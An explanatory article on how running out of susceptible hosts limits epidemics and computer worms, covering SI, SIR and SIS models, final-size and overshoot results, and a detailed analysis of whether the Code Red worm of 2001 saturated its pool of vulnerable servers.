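# Running out of hosts: how the supply of susceptible hosts limits epidemics, computer worms and self-spreading AI

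## What does it mean for an outbreak to run out of hosts?

An outbreak is the spread of a *replicator*, which is anything that copies itself from one host to another. Viruses do this between people, and some programs do it between computers. More recent examples are harmful instructions that pass between AI agents (programs built on language models that read messages and act on them) and, potentially, AI systems that copy themselves from machine to machine. To keep spreading, a replicator needs hosts it has not yet infected, and every infection leaves one fewer. Epidemiologists worked out the consequences for diseases about a century ago, and computer scientists adopted their mathematics once programs began to spread across the internet.

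A *worm* is a program that spreads from computer to computer without a person's help. In the university lecture *Malware*, Paxson (2017) distinguishes worms from computer viruses, which often spread more slowly because a user must act before each new copy can run.

A *susceptible host* is an uninfected person, computer or AI agent that a replicator can infect. A replicator's *susceptible pool* is all the susceptible hosts it can reach, and it is usually far smaller than the surrounding population. For example, a worm that exploits a flaw in one make of web server can infect only the servers of that make that it can reach. A flawed server behind a firewall that blocks the worm is outside the pool. *Depletion* is the shrinking of the pool caused by its members becoming infected.

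### A hundred computers

In a simple example, one computer in a pool of 100 is infected. Each infected computer contacts two others a day, picked at random, and infects any that are still susceptible. Nobody patches the computers, and infected ones stay infected. The outbreak runs as follows, with the results rounded to whole computers each day.

| Day | Infected at the start of the day | Contacts | New infections | New infections per infected computer |
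|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 15 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 24 | 48 | 29 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 53 | 106 | 31 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 84 | 168 | 13 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 97 | 194 | 3 | 0.03 |

For the first two days, nearly every contact reaches an uninfected computer, and the number of infected computers triples daily. On day five, about 56 of the 106 contacts reach computers that were already infected that morning, and about 19 more reach computers that another contact infected earlier that day. On day seven, 97 infected computers make 194 contacts and find only three new hosts. Each infected computer still makes two contacts a day and the example includes no defences, so growth slows only because most contacts reach computers that are already infected.

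Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, wrote the same rule down for worms that pick their targets at random. An infected host that finds *K* new hosts per hour at the start of an outbreak finds only *K*(1 − *a*) per hour once a share *a* of the pool is infected. *K* is the *initial infection rate*. In the example it is two per day, and with 90 per cent of the pool infected it would leave each computer finding one new host every five days. (The table's figures come out somewhat lower than the rule gives, because contacts made on the same day can double up.)

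Epidemiologists more often count new infections per infected host than per hour. The *basic reproduction number*, R0, is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects while it is infectious, when all the others are susceptible. If owners cleaned each computer after five days, R0 in the example would be 10. R0 has no finite value for infections that never end, which is a good reason to quote *K* for a worm that nobody removes. The *effective reproduction number* is the same average at a given moment, allowing for depletion and any countermeasures. It falls as susceptible hosts run out, while R0 stays fixed because it describes the start of the outbreak. The outbreak grows when the effective number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

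### What happens to a host after infection

The computers in the table stayed infected permanently. Modellers call this an *SI model*, for susceptible and infected, and the outbreak in such a model can stop growing only when every host in the pool is infected.

If each infected host now recovers after one day and is immune from then on, we have an *SIR model*. The R stands for "recovered" or "removed" and includes hosts that have died as well as those that have become immune. Each host still makes two contacts during its one infectious day, so R0 is 2. In a pool of 100 hosts with one initially infected, the daily numbers of new infections are 2, 4, 7, 11, 15, 16, 12, 7, 3 and 1. The outbreak then ends, with 21 hosts never infected.

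The outbreak begins to turn when roughly half the hosts are still susceptible. At that point, an infected host's two contacts lead to one new infection on average, so each infected host just about replaces itself, and a little later it no longer does. Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* that, for any R0 above 1, the number of infected hosts peaks when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0. The outbreak continues after the peak because the hosts infected at that point go on to infect others. The share of the pool infected by the end is the *final size*, here 79 per cent. The share infected after the peak is the *overshoot*, here 23 per cent of the pool.

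Kermack and McKendrick (1927) developed the theory in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*. They showed that an epidemic begins to wane once the density of susceptible people falls to a threshold, and that it generally ends before it has infected them all. At the time, people commonly thought epidemics ended because the susceptible people had run out or because the germ had lost its virulence. Kermack and McKendrick argued that the end of an epidemic doesn't prove either explanation.

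In an *SIS model*, hosts become susceptible again after they recover. For example, a reboot may clear a worm from a computer, but if nobody patches the computer, the same worm can infect it again. Because recovered hosts return to the susceptible pool, the outbreak settles at the level where new infections and recoveries balance. For an R0 of 2, about half the hosts are infected at that level. SIS and *SIR* outbreaks can look much the same at first and differ later. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* compares them at an R0 of 1.5. The number of infected hosts tends to zero under SIR but remains high under SIS, which also produces more infections in total. Which model suits a worm depends on what owners do with their machines. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) reject SIS for a single worm, arguing that a computer is probably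 immune to that worm once somebody has cleaned or patched it.

### Saturation and burnout

People say that both the 100-computer outbreak and the 79-host outbreak "ran out of hosts", a phrase that covers two different conditions. *Saturation* means that nearly every host in the pool is infected, whether or not the infections last. *Burnout* means that an outbreak ends because infected hosts recover or die faster than they infect new ones, leaving some hosts never infected.

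A worm that fills its pool and stays there has saturated it but has not burned out. On day eight of the first example all 100 computers are infected and making 200 contacts a day. Plug in one more vulnerable computer and about two of those contacts will reach it within a day. The worm has stopped growing, and it is as much of a nuisance as it will ever be. After the SIR outbreak, by contrast, the replicator is gone, and the 21 hosts that escaped are safe until somebody brings it in again. (An outbreak can do both. With a high enough R0, an SIR outbreak infects almost the entire pool and then dies out.)

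In *The probability of epidemic burnout in the stochastic SIR model*, Parsons, Bolker and colleagues (2024) define burnout as the extinction of a newly arrived pathogen after a major epidemic. They calculate that for typical short infections that leave people immune, burnout is almost certain in a population that mixes evenly, even when births add new susceptible people. Some of these diseases do persist, so something besides births must help keep them going.

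### Other ways an outbreak can end

A count of infected hosts that climbs and then levels off looks like depletion. Several other causes produce much the same curve.

Patching a computer or vaccinating a person removes a host from the pool without infecting it. This slows spread the same way depletion by infection does, by leaving fewer hosts to find, but without the harm of infection. Zou and colleagues credit human countermeasures with ending most worms and viruses, which they say die away without infecting many computers. They don't measure this general claim, but it is a reason not to assume that every decline means an outbreak has used up its hosts by infecting them.

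Changes in behaviour can reduce contacts, but they don't reduce the number of susceptible people. People who stay at home during an epidemic remain as susceptible as before, and they are exposed to the infection when they go out again. In the simulations in *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics*, where immunity wears off over time, distancing in response to rising cases lowered the peak substantially but did little to end the epidemic.

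Blocking contact can stop an outbreak before it runs out of hosts. Network operators can filter a worm's traffic or disconnect machines, and doctors can isolate patients. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* estimates the effect of isolation on a hantavirus that can pass between people. If an outbreak starts with one infected person and R0 is 2.12, isolating more than half of cases gives a better than 90 per cent chance that transmission dies out within four months. If R0 is 3.35, the same chance requires isolating more than 70 per cent of cases. Nearly everybody would still be susceptible when these outbreaks ended.

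Chance also ended many outbreaks in the same simulations. Even with no isolation, over 70 per cent of the outbreaks at the lower R0 died out. An infection that starts from one host can fail to spread because the first few hosts happen to infect nobody. *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence*, a modelling study of wild mammals, separates such failures (fewer than five cases in all) from burnout after a first wave, and finds that they occur with probability 1/R0, or in half of all introductions at an R0 of 2. The figure for Andes virus is higher, probably because those simulations let a few patients cause a large share of the infections. Chance can also end an outbreak later, once few susceptible hosts are left. *Does homologous reinfection drive multiple-wave influenza outbreaks?* fits a model to a two-wave influenza epidemic on the island of Tristan da Cunha in 1971.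 The risk of the epidemic dying out by chance stayed below 5 per cent until the second wave was declining, then rose quickly as the susceptible pool emptied.

Software can stop spreading because its author programmed in a stopping date, which has no parallel in disease. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that targeted industrial control systems, was due to shut itself off on 24 June 2012, according to Paxson. Analysts have to find such a date in the program itself because they can't predict it from counts of infected computers.

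Finally, a replicator's own traffic can slow it down. The Slammer worm of 2003 at first spread along the expected growth curve, then fell below it because its copies were sending more traffic than the network could carry. Many vulnerable computers may remain when this happens, and spread can pick up again if the congestion clears.

These causes often act together, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which one was mainly responsible. Staniford and colleagues interpreted the levelling-off of Code Red, a worm of July 2001, as near saturation. Zou and colleagues, who allowed for patching and congestion, estimated that it had reached only about 60 per cent of the susceptible servers online by the same hour. The cause affects how far a second outbreak could spread, because depletion leaves few hosts to infect, while a stopping date or a temporary block may leave most of the pool still susceptible.

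### Size against speed

The claim being tested is that the size of the pool, not the speed of spread, limits the damage. The example of the 100 computers makes this plausible. If each infected computer makes four contacts a day instead of two, the worm infects all 100 in five days instead of seven, but the damage is the same. With two contacts a day and a pool of 1,000 computers, the worm takes eleven days and infects ten times as many.

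Speed matters a great deal, though, when there is a defender. If an administrator patches every uninfected computer at the end of day four, the slower worm will have infected 53 of the pool of 100 by then, and the faster one 98. The pool still limits how many computers a worm can infect, but how close the worm gets to that limit depends on how fast it spreads and how soon the administrator acts. Where hosts recover and become immune, speed can change the total even without a defender, because more contacts per day mean a higher R0, and a higher R0 leaves fewer hosts uninfected.

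The number of vulnerable computers and the speed of a worm are also hard to separate in practice, because many worms look for hosts by trying internet addresses at random. In Paxson's example, an infected computer tries 250 addresses per unit of time, and if 2 per cent of addresses belong to vulnerable computers, it finds five. If the number of vulnerable computers doubles, it finds ten. A worm with more potential hosts therefore spreads faster, and when one worm does more harm than another, it may have had both more hosts and greater speed.

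A count of infected hosts also leaves out some of the damage a worm does. Slammer spread so fast that its traffic clogged the access links it travelled over. This slowed the worm, but it also harmed anyone who depended on those links, whether or not their own computer was vulnerable.

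## How many hosts does an unchecked outbreak reach before it stops?

If nobody intervenes and infected hosts never recover, an outbreak reaches every host in its pool, however slowly it spreads. If hosts recover and become immune, it stops before reaching them all, and the share it misses depends only on R0. If the pool refills with new susceptible hosts, the outbreak may never stop.

### When hosts stay infected

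Call the infected share of the pool *a*. Each infected host finds new hosts at the rate *K*(1 − *a*), so the infected share as a whole grows at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = *Ka*(1 − *a*)

This is the SI equation. The easiest way to solve it is to follow the odds, *a*/(1 − *a*), which are the number of infected hosts for each uninfected one. Under the SI equation the odds grow exponentially and never slow down:

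*a*/(1 − *a*) = (starting odds) × exp(*Kt*)

Here exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Because the odds grow without limit, *a* approaches 1. The graph of *a* against time is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve.

*K* only multiplies time in the solution, so it affects when the outbreak reaches a given share of the pool but not whether it does. Suppose a worm starts on one computer in a pool of a million. It has infected half the pool when *Kt* is 13.8 and all but about one computer when *Kt* is 27.6. At a *K* of 1.8 per hour, it reaches those points after 7.7 hours and 15.3 hours. Doubling *K* halves both times.

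New infections per hour peak when half the pool is infected. Under the equation Zou and colleagues use, the rate has already fallen below two-thirds of its peak by the time about 80 per cent of the pool is infected, which is where they place the start of the slowdown. The second half of the curve mirrors the first, so infecting the last few hosts takes as long as the slow start did.

### When hosts recover

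The SIR model needs three shares, which add up to 1: *S* for susceptible hosts, *I* for infected ones and *R* for those that have recovered or died. It also needs a recovery rate, γ (gamma). If the average infection lasts five days, γ is 0.2 per day. The equations are

d*S*/d*t* = −*KSI*

d*I*/d*t* = *KSI* − γ*I*

d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*

The term *KSI* is the rate of new infections. It is proportional to the number of infected hosts and to the chance that a contact reaches a susceptible host. When all other hosts are susceptible, an infected host infects others at the rate *K* for an average time of 1/γ, so R0 = *K*/γ. If γ is zero, the equations reduce to the SI model.

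They are based on the assumptions that the pool is closed, so no hosts join or leave; that hosts mix evenly and are equally easy to infect; that *K* and γ stay constant; and that immunity lasts.

It also follows from the second equation that the number of infected hosts peaks when the susceptible share falls to 1/R0. The right-hand side equals *I* × (*KS* − γ), so the number of infected hosts grows while *S* is above γ/*K*, which equals 1/R0, and shrinks once *S* falls below it. The share no longer susceptible at the peak, 1 − 1/R0, is the *herd immunity threshold*. It is half the pool at an R0 of 2 and two-thirds at an R0 of 3.

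Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025) point out in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* that the number of infected hosts peaks exactly at this threshold in the simple SIR model, but not in general. If infectiousness rises and falls over the course of an infection, the number of infected hosts can peak at a different point.

### The share that escapes

To find the final size, we can get rid of time altogether and ask how *I* changes as *S* falls. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

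d*I*/d*S* = −1 + 1/(R0 × *S*)

The −1 is there because every host that leaves *S* enters *I*. The other term accounts for the recoveries that happen meanwhile. Integrating both sides shows that one combination of *S* and *I* keeps the same value from the first day of the outbreak to the last:

*I* + *S* − ln(*S*)/R0 = constant

(ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp.) At the start almost everybody is susceptible, so *S* is about 1, *I* is about 0 and ln(*S*) is about 0. The constant is therefore 1. At the end nobody is infected, so *I* is 0 again. If *S*∞ is the share never infected, then

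*S*∞ − ln(*S*∞)/R0 = 1

Moving the terms around gives ln(*S*∞) = R0(*S*∞ − 1), and taking exp of both sides gives the *final-size relation*:

*S*∞ = exp(R0(*S*∞ − 1))

*S*∞ is on both sides, so the usual way to solve the relation is to guess and feed the answer back in. For an R0 of 2, a guess of 0.5 gives 0.37. Putting 0.37 in gives 0.28, then 0.24, then 0.22, and the numbers settle at 0.203. About 20 per cent of hosts escape and 80 per cent do not, close to the 79 in the earlier pool of 100. (*S*∞ = 1 also solves the relation. It describes a pool where the outbreak never began.)

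| R0 | Infected by the peak | Infected after the peak | Final size | Most infected at one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 9% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 25% | 58% | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 80% | 15% |
| 3 | 67% | 27% | 94% | 30% |
| 5 | 80% | 19% | 99% | 48% |

The last column uses the formula 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0, which Marsh (2025) gives in *Daily Profile of COVID-19 Infections in Germany, throughout the Pandemic*.

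An infection that could in principle reach every host still misses some by chance, which is how Diekmann and colleagues interpret the final-size relation. In the outbreak with an R0 of 2 that infects 80 per cent of the pool, the average host receives 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 contacts that could infect it over the whole outbreak. The contacts land at random, so some hosts get three or four and others get none. The probability of getting none is exp(−1.6), or 20 per cent, which is the share that escaped. A higher R0 makes that share smaller but never zero.

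The relation also holds in more general models than the three equations above. Kermack and McKendrick's original model let infectiousness vary with the time since infection, and Diekmann and colleagues show that the final size in that model also depends only on R0. Marsh notes that adding a delay before hosts become infectious, or varying how long they stay infectious, leaves the result unchanged. *Dynamics of multi-stage infections on networks* (2015) divides each infection into stages and compares outbreaks with different numbers of stages. The number of infected hosts changes over time in radically different ways, but the final size is the same if the overall chance of transmission across a link is the same.

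The final-size equation applies only to outbreaks that take off. The earlier figure, that half of all introductions fail at an R0 of 2, holds if the length of infection varies randomly, as the SIR equations assume. If every infection lasts equally long and is equally infectious, the chance of take-off at the same R0 is 80 per cent by Marsh's formulas. In that case, the chance of take-off and the final size are solutions of the same equation.

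The final-size relation also ignores hosts that are immune when the outbreak begins. Suppose R0 is 3 in a fully susceptible population, but a third of the population is already immune. Each early case then infects two others, and the outbreak infects 80 per cent of the susceptible people, or 53 per cent of the whole population. Without prior immunity, it would infect 94 per cent. In a real epidemic, nobody knows R0 or the immune share at first, and a high R0 with much immunity can look like a lower R0 with none. Earn and Parsons (2025) revise the final-size relation to include prior immunity and present a way to estimate R0 and the immune share separately from outbreak data.

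### When a faster outbreak infects more

An outbreak's final size depends on *K* and γ only through their ratio, R0. An infection that lasts five days with a *K* of 0.4 per day has an R0 of 2, as does one that lasts twelve hours with a *K* of 4 per day. Both reach 80 per cent of the pool, but the second does so ten times faster. *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks* (2023) makes use of this by measuring time in units of the average infection's length, so that γ equals 1 and R0 is the only number left to choose.

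If *K* rises and infections last as long as before, R0 rises with it and the outbreak infects more hosts. The size of the increase depends on the starting R0. Doubling *K* raises the final size from 18 to 84 per cent of the pool if R0 was 1.1, and from 80 to 98 per cent if it was 2. If R0 was 5, doubling *K* adds almost nothing, because the outbreak would already have infected more than 99 per cent of the pool.

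Faster infection increases the total number of hosts infected, unless hosts never stop being infectious or recovery speeds up in proportion. The effect is largest when R0 is just above 1 and very small when R0 is already high. This assumes that the outbreak runs its course and no defender steps in.

The early growth in cases is a poor guide to an outbreak's final size. Early on, the number of infected hosts grows at the rate *K* − γ. Three outbreaks could all start out doubling every three and a half days, with infections that last 2.5 days on average in the first, five in the second and ten in the third. Marsh's formula for the SIR model puts their R0 at 1.5, 2 and 3, so they would go on to infect 58, 80 and 94 per cent of their pools, even though their early case counts would look the same. Knowing the average duration of an infection may not be enough either. If each infection passes to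 the next host after exactly five days, rather than after a varying time that averages five, the same early growth implies an R0 of 2.7 and a final size of about 92 per cent.

The final-size relation gives the share of hosts infected, which does not depend on the size of the pool if R0 is fixed. A pool ten times larger then has ten times as many infections. For a worm that tries addresses at random, however, *K* grows in proportion to the number of vulnerable computers, and so does R0 if owners take as long as before to clean their machines. If R0 is 1.5 and the number of vulnerable computers doubles, R0 rises to 3, the infected share rises from 58 to 94 per cent, and the worm infects more than three times as many computers.

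### Infections after the peak

The overshoot, which equals 1/R0 − *S*∞, grows in the table until R0 is around 2 and then shrinks. Nguyen and colleagues proved that in the SIR model the overshoot cannot exceed 29.84 per cent of the population.

Their proof turns the overshoot into a function of *S*∞ alone. The final-size relation can be rearranged as R0 = ln(*S*∞)/(*S*∞ − 1). Substituting that into 1/R0 − *S*∞ gives

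overshoot = (*S*∞ − 1)/ln(*S*∞) − *S*∞

The largest overshoot is where the slope of this function is zero, which happens when

(ln *S*∞)² = ln *S*∞ − 1 + 1/*S*∞

The solution is *S*∞ = 0.1664. Putting it into the earlier formulas gives an overshoot of 0.2984 at an R0 of 2.151. About five in six hosts catch the infection in such an outbreak.

The overshoot has a maximum because raising R0 has two opposing effects. It increases the total number of hosts infected, which adds to the overshoot, but it also increases the share of them infected before the peak, which reduces it. Nearly half of all infections come after the peak at an R0 of 1.1, but fewer than a fifth do at an R0 of 5, because few hosts remain to infect by then.

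(The earlier example with 100 hosts had an overshoot of 23 rather than 30. It moved in steps of a whole day, and one day's infections took the pool from 60 susceptible hosts to 44, well past the turning point at 50.)

Some infections after the peak can be avoided without protecting anybody permanently. If people cut their contacts as the outbreak nears the threshold, the infected can recover while about 1/R0 of the pool is still susceptible, and an infection that comes back later can't grow into a new outbreak. *The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (2024) models people who adopt protective behaviour in response to an epidemic. In one limiting case, the epidemic ends at the threshold, with no overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues also added vaccination to their model in several ways, and the overshoot stayed below the bound each time. In their rough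 comparison, the first Covid-19 wave in Manaus, Brazil, was close to the prediction, though they assumed the wave was practically unmitigated.

The assumption of constant rates fails when people change their behaviour. Zou and colleagues think it is reasonable for diseases but doubtful for worms, whose own traffic can slow them down. They also object that the SIR model removes only infected hosts, while patching also removes susceptible ones. Slower spread and patching both tend to leave more hosts uninfected than the final-size relation predicts, as does uneven susceptibility. Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2026) show in *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* that the rate of new infections depends on the average susceptibility of the hosts still uninfected. The most easily infected hosts tend to be infected first, so that average falls as the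 outbreak goes on.

### When the pool refills

New susceptible hosts push the other way. The extreme case is the SIS model, whose equation is the SI equation with recoveries taken off:

d*I*/d*t* = *KI*(1 − *I*) − γ*I*

The infected share stops changing when *K*(1 − *I*) equals γ, which gives *I* = 1 − 1/R0. This is one-half for an R0 of 2 and two-thirds for an R0 of 3. If the share rises above this level, recoveries outnumber new infections and bring it back down. The reverse happens if it falls below.

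In a finite pool, even a persistent outbreak eventually ends, because chance will at some point clear every host at the same time. Schreiber, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Extinction and Quasi-Stationarity for Discrete-Time, Endemic SIS and SIR Models*, show that extinction is certain in models that include chance, whatever the value of R0. In a large pool, however, extinction can take so long that the outbreak effectively continues indefinitely.

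When recovered hosts become susceptible again, the total number of infections also depends on how fast the infection spreads and clears. Take an SIS infection with an R0 of 2 that lasts five days. A tenth of the pool catches it each day, so the average host has it every ten days. If the infection lasts twelve hours and spreads ten times as fast, R0 is still 2 and half the pool is still infected at any moment, but the average host now catches it daily. A worm that deletes a file each time it arrives would do ten times as much damage at the faster rate, while one that slows down a computer for as long as it is there would do the same damage at either rate.

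Most infections fall somewhere between no immunity and permanent immunity. A model in which immunity wears off is called an *SIRS model*. The susceptible share at which an infection holds steady is still 1/R0, because each infected host must infect one other on average. The remaining hosts are divided between infected and immune in proportion to how long hosts spend in each state. If R0 is 2 and infections last ten days, the steady share of hosts infected is 50 per cent with no immunity, about 6 per cent if immunity lasts ten weeks on average, and 0.14 per cent if it lasts ten years.

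Births have the same effect as waning immunity, but more slowly. If immunity is lifelong and people live for 70 years, the steady level of infection is about 0.02 per cent, or 200 people in a city of a million. *Exact analytical solutions of the Susceptible-Infected-Recovered (SIR) epidemic model* (2014) shows that the SIR equations with births and deaths settle at a steady level of infection when the infection can persist.

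When immunity wanes, an outbreak may take a long time to settle to a steady level. In simulations of an SIRS model with an R0 of 2, *A geometric analysis of the SIRS model with secondary infections* (2023) finds that the first epidemic cuts the susceptible share from nearly 100 per cent to about 20. In the slowest case, a second very large epidemic follows after a long gap, then a third, and the model is still far from its steady level. In *Oscillation in the SIRS model*, Marenduzzo, Brown and colleagues (2025) find that the waves may never die down, because the model could produce regular cycles of epidemic and recovery when they added random noise or placed the hosts on a grid where location matters. They argue that the repeated waves of the omicron variant of Covid-19 need no further explanation, such as new variants or changes in behaviour. That is an inference from a simple model, which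 shows that waning immunity could have been enough to cause the waves but doesn't rule out other causes.

### Dying out between waves

To cause a second wave, an infection has to survive the trough after the first. If R0 is again 2, immunity is lifelong and people live for 70 years, the first wave leaves 20 per cent of people susceptible. The infection can't grow until births have raised that share to 50 per cent, which takes about 33 years. In that time, a ten-day infection would have to pass along an unbroken chain of more than a thousand people, while each case infects fewer than one other on average.

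This can happen in the equations because the infected share can become arbitrarily small without reaching zero. In this example, it falls far below the equivalent of one person in the world's population. A real outbreak has a whole number of infected hosts, and it ends when that number reaches zero.

Parsons and colleagues calculated the probability of burnout. They used the ordinary SIR equations with births and deaths for the large part of the epidemic, then switched to a model of chance infections and recoveries for the trough, where numbers are small. The resulting formula closely matches their much slower computer simulations for biologically plausible values. Longer infections always make burnout less likely. The chance of persistence is lowest at an intermediate R0, which is about 2.57 for the shortest infections and falls towards 2 for longer ones.

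The overshoot, which is the gap in the susceptible share that births have to close before the infection can grow again, helps to explain why. It is widest at an R0 of 2.15. The gap is small when R0 is close to 1 because the first wave is small. It is also small when R0 is high because, although the first wave infects nearly everyone, the infection can grow again once a small share of the population is susceptible. An infection with an R0 between 2 and 3 has a large first wave and needs a larger share of the population to be susceptible before it can grow again.

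*The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence* modelled infections in wild mammal populations. Once an infection had taken off, it was less likely to die out in larger populations and in those with more frequent births and deaths. It was more likely to die out when hosts recovered faster.

Waning immunity can shorten the trough from decades to months. *The probability that an emerging infectious disease will burn out* (2024), a conference poster, extends the formula of Parsons and colleagues to the SIRS model and finds that burnout is less likely when immunity fades sooner. It concludes that the virus that causes Covid-19 was almost certain to persist once the first outbreak had taken off.

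Computers are replaced faster than people, so a worm's trough could also be short. Suppose owners replace a third of a pool's computers every year, and the new ones have the same flaw. After a first wave with an R0 of 2, the susceptible share would be back at 50 per cent in about 17 months. A worm that stayed on each computer for a month would need only about 17 successive infections to last until then, and a single infected computer that nobody cleaned could keep the worm going for that whole time.

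## Did Code Red run out of computers to infect?

In July 2001, Code Red infected hundreds of thousands of computers in a single day, which let researchers compare these equations with a real worm. Its growth slowed towards evening, and at midnight it stopped spreading because its author had programmed it to. This left people arguing over what share of the vulnerable computers was still uninfected.

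Code Red exploited a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web-server software. The security company eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001 and Microsoft released a patch eight days later, but many owners did not install it. The worm's first version appeared in mid-July and spread slowly, because every copy tried the same addresses in the same order and kept returning to computers that other copies had already tried. The second version, in which each copy tried its own random addresses, started to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Both versions could infect the same computers, so the difference in how fast they spread came from how they searched for them.

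### Counting infected computers from unused addresses

Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 computers infected in less than 14 hours. They used a *network telescope*, a block of unused internet addresses whose incoming traffic shows which computers are scanning at random. Because no computers use these addresses, most requests for web pages sent to them come from scans.

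Moore and colleagues' main telescope, at the University of California, San Diego, covered 1/256 of all internet addresses. They added data from two smaller networks at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, each covering 1/65,536. They treated a computer as infected once it had sent web requests to at least two of the unused addresses. Requiring two requests helped to exclude traffic from denial-of-service attacks with forged sender addresses.

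A large telescope detects an infected computer sooner than a small one. Moore and colleagues observed that each infected computer sent roughly 11 probes a second. At that rate, one probe would land in the San Diego telescope every 23 seconds on average, but only about every 100 minutes in a network the size of either Berkeley one. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) plots the same outbreak as the different monitors recorded it, and the Berkeley curve rises more slowly than the main San Diego one for this reason. Someone with only the Berkeley data could have mistaken the delay in detection for slower spread.

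The San Diego data are also weak for the busiest part of the day. At 16:30 a filter installed on a campus router to relieve congestion from the worm cut off the main monitor. From then on the researchers relied on a sample of the router's traffic records, which have a gap between 16:51 and 17:21. New infections reached 2,000 a minute at about the time the main monitor was cut off, but the researchers don't know how long that rate lasted.

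### The growth curve in July

Moore and colleagues compared their counts with the logistic curve, using a pool of 360,000 computers, a *K* of 1.6 per hour and a midpoint at 16:00. The curve fits the rapid growth between 11:00 and 16:30 reasonably well. It also gives about the right peak rate of new infections. Under the SI equation, that peak is *K* × pool size ÷ 4, or 144,000 an hour. This is 2,400 a minute, compared with the observed 2,000.

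On this curve, the worm would have infected 99 per cent of its pool by 19:00 and all but about one computer by midnight. Moore and colleagues noted, however, that the counts departed from the curve near the top. They attributed this to the midnight stop and to owners repairing or disconnecting computers during the day. They wrote that growth was slowing, but that the worm would have infected more computers if it had kept running.

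We can't determine from the fit whether 360,000 was the true size of the pool. A logistic curve always levels off at the pool size chosen for it, so fitting one to a count that levels off near 359,000 gives a pool of about 360,000. If patching or congestion had stopped the worm at 359,000 when the pool was twice as large, the fitted pool would still have been about the same. An outbreak lasting several days might have answered the question, but this one stopped at midnight.

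### Nearly all of the pool, or 60 per cent?

Stuart Staniford, who ran a computer security company, worked out the SI model for Code Red on the night of the outbreak. In *Code-Red*, a post to a security mailing list, he warned that the work was hasty (Staniford, 2001). He assumed that all infected computers scanned at the same constant rate, which would make the number of scans arriving at any one network proportional to the number of infected computers.

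He had hourly scan counts from the Chemical Abstracts Service in Ohio. They rose from about 37,000 in the hour starting at 15:00 to 521,000 in the hour starting at 19:00, then barely changed for the next two hours. A logistic curve with a *K* of 1.8 per hour fitted these counts well. On the version of the curve that Staniford and colleagues later published, the worm had infected about 98 per cent of the vulnerable computers by 19:00.

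Staniford's data ended between 21:00 and 22:00. Zou and colleagues had scan counts for the whole day from two networks, and both fell between 20:00 and midnight. The SI model can't produce a fall, because its infected computers never stop scanning.

To explain it, Zou and colleagues built what they called the *two-factor model*. One factor is what people did to protect their computers, and the other is congestion. With *S* and *I* again standing for the susceptible and infected shares of the pool, and *J* for the share that has ever been infected, their equations become

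d*S*/d*t* = −*K*(1 − *I*)³*SI* − μ*SJ*

d*I*/d*t* = *K*(1 − *I*)³*SI* − γ*I*

The term γ*I* is the same as in the SIR model and stands for owners cleaning or disconnecting infected computers. The term μ*SJ* (μ is the Greek letter mu) removes computers that owners patch before the worm reaches them. It is proportional to *J* because more owners hear about a worm as it infects more computers. The factor (1 − *I*)³ represents congestion. When 30 per cent of the pool is infected, congestion cuts the rate at which each copy infects new computers by about two thirds.

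In this model, the infected share peaks when *K*(1 − *I*)³*S* falls to γ. After that, owners clean computers faster than the worm infects new ones, so the number of scans falls, as it did that evening. The telescope data are consistent with this, since more than 150,000 of roughly 350,000 infected computers had gone silent before midnight, according to Zou and colleagues. In their solution of the equations, the worm had by 19:00 infected only about 60 per cent of the vulnerable servers online.

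They also simulated the outbreak with neither factor, each factor alone and both, running each version 100 times. The version with both matched the telescope's curve better than the version with neither. Chance made almost no difference. At any given time, the 100 runs with both factors differed from one another by at most 0.23 per cent of the pool.

The case for the two-factor model is strong for the evening, when something must have been taking infected computers out of action. The case for the 60 per cent figure is weaker. Zou and colleagues chose the rates and the strength of the congestion to match the data, and a model with that many adjustable numbers can match a simple curve in more than one way. They also assumed a pool of a million computers. Sixty per cent of that would be 600,000 infected by 19:00, far more than the telescope counted all day, so the model matches the shape of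 the observed curve but not its height.

Congestion clearly slowed the Slammer worm, but the evidence that it slowed Code Red is indirect. Zou and colleagues cite reports from a router manufacturer that the scans made some routers run out of memory and restart, but they don't measure how much this reduced scanning. They also mention a possible disturbance to internet routing, but acknowledge that other researchers doubt it happened.

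Some of the fall in scans may have come from people switching off their computers at the end of the working day. Moore and colleagues found in August that the number of active infected computers rose sharply at about eight in the morning local time and fell in the afternoon and evening. They suspected that many were office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server. About 44 per cent of the computers infected on 19 July were in the United States, and the working day was ending on the east coast as the scans declined.

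The figure of 150,000 silent computers may also be too high. Moore and colleagues considered a computer inactive after the last probe they recorded from it. From 16:30 they had only sampled records, which could easily miss a computer's last hours of scanning and make it seem to have stopped early. They reported that most of the computers stopped in the hour before midnight.

### Why a larger pool makes a worm spread faster

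For a worm that scans at random, we can calculate *K* from the size of the pool. There are 2³² possible internet addresses under the system Code Red used, or about 4.3 billion. If *N* of them belong to vulnerable computers, each scan has a chance of *N*/2³² of finding one. A computer that makes *s* scans a second therefore finds

*K* = *s* × *N*/2³²

vulnerable computers per second at the start of an outbreak, or 3,600 times that per hour. With a pool of 360,000, about one scan in 12,000 succeeds.

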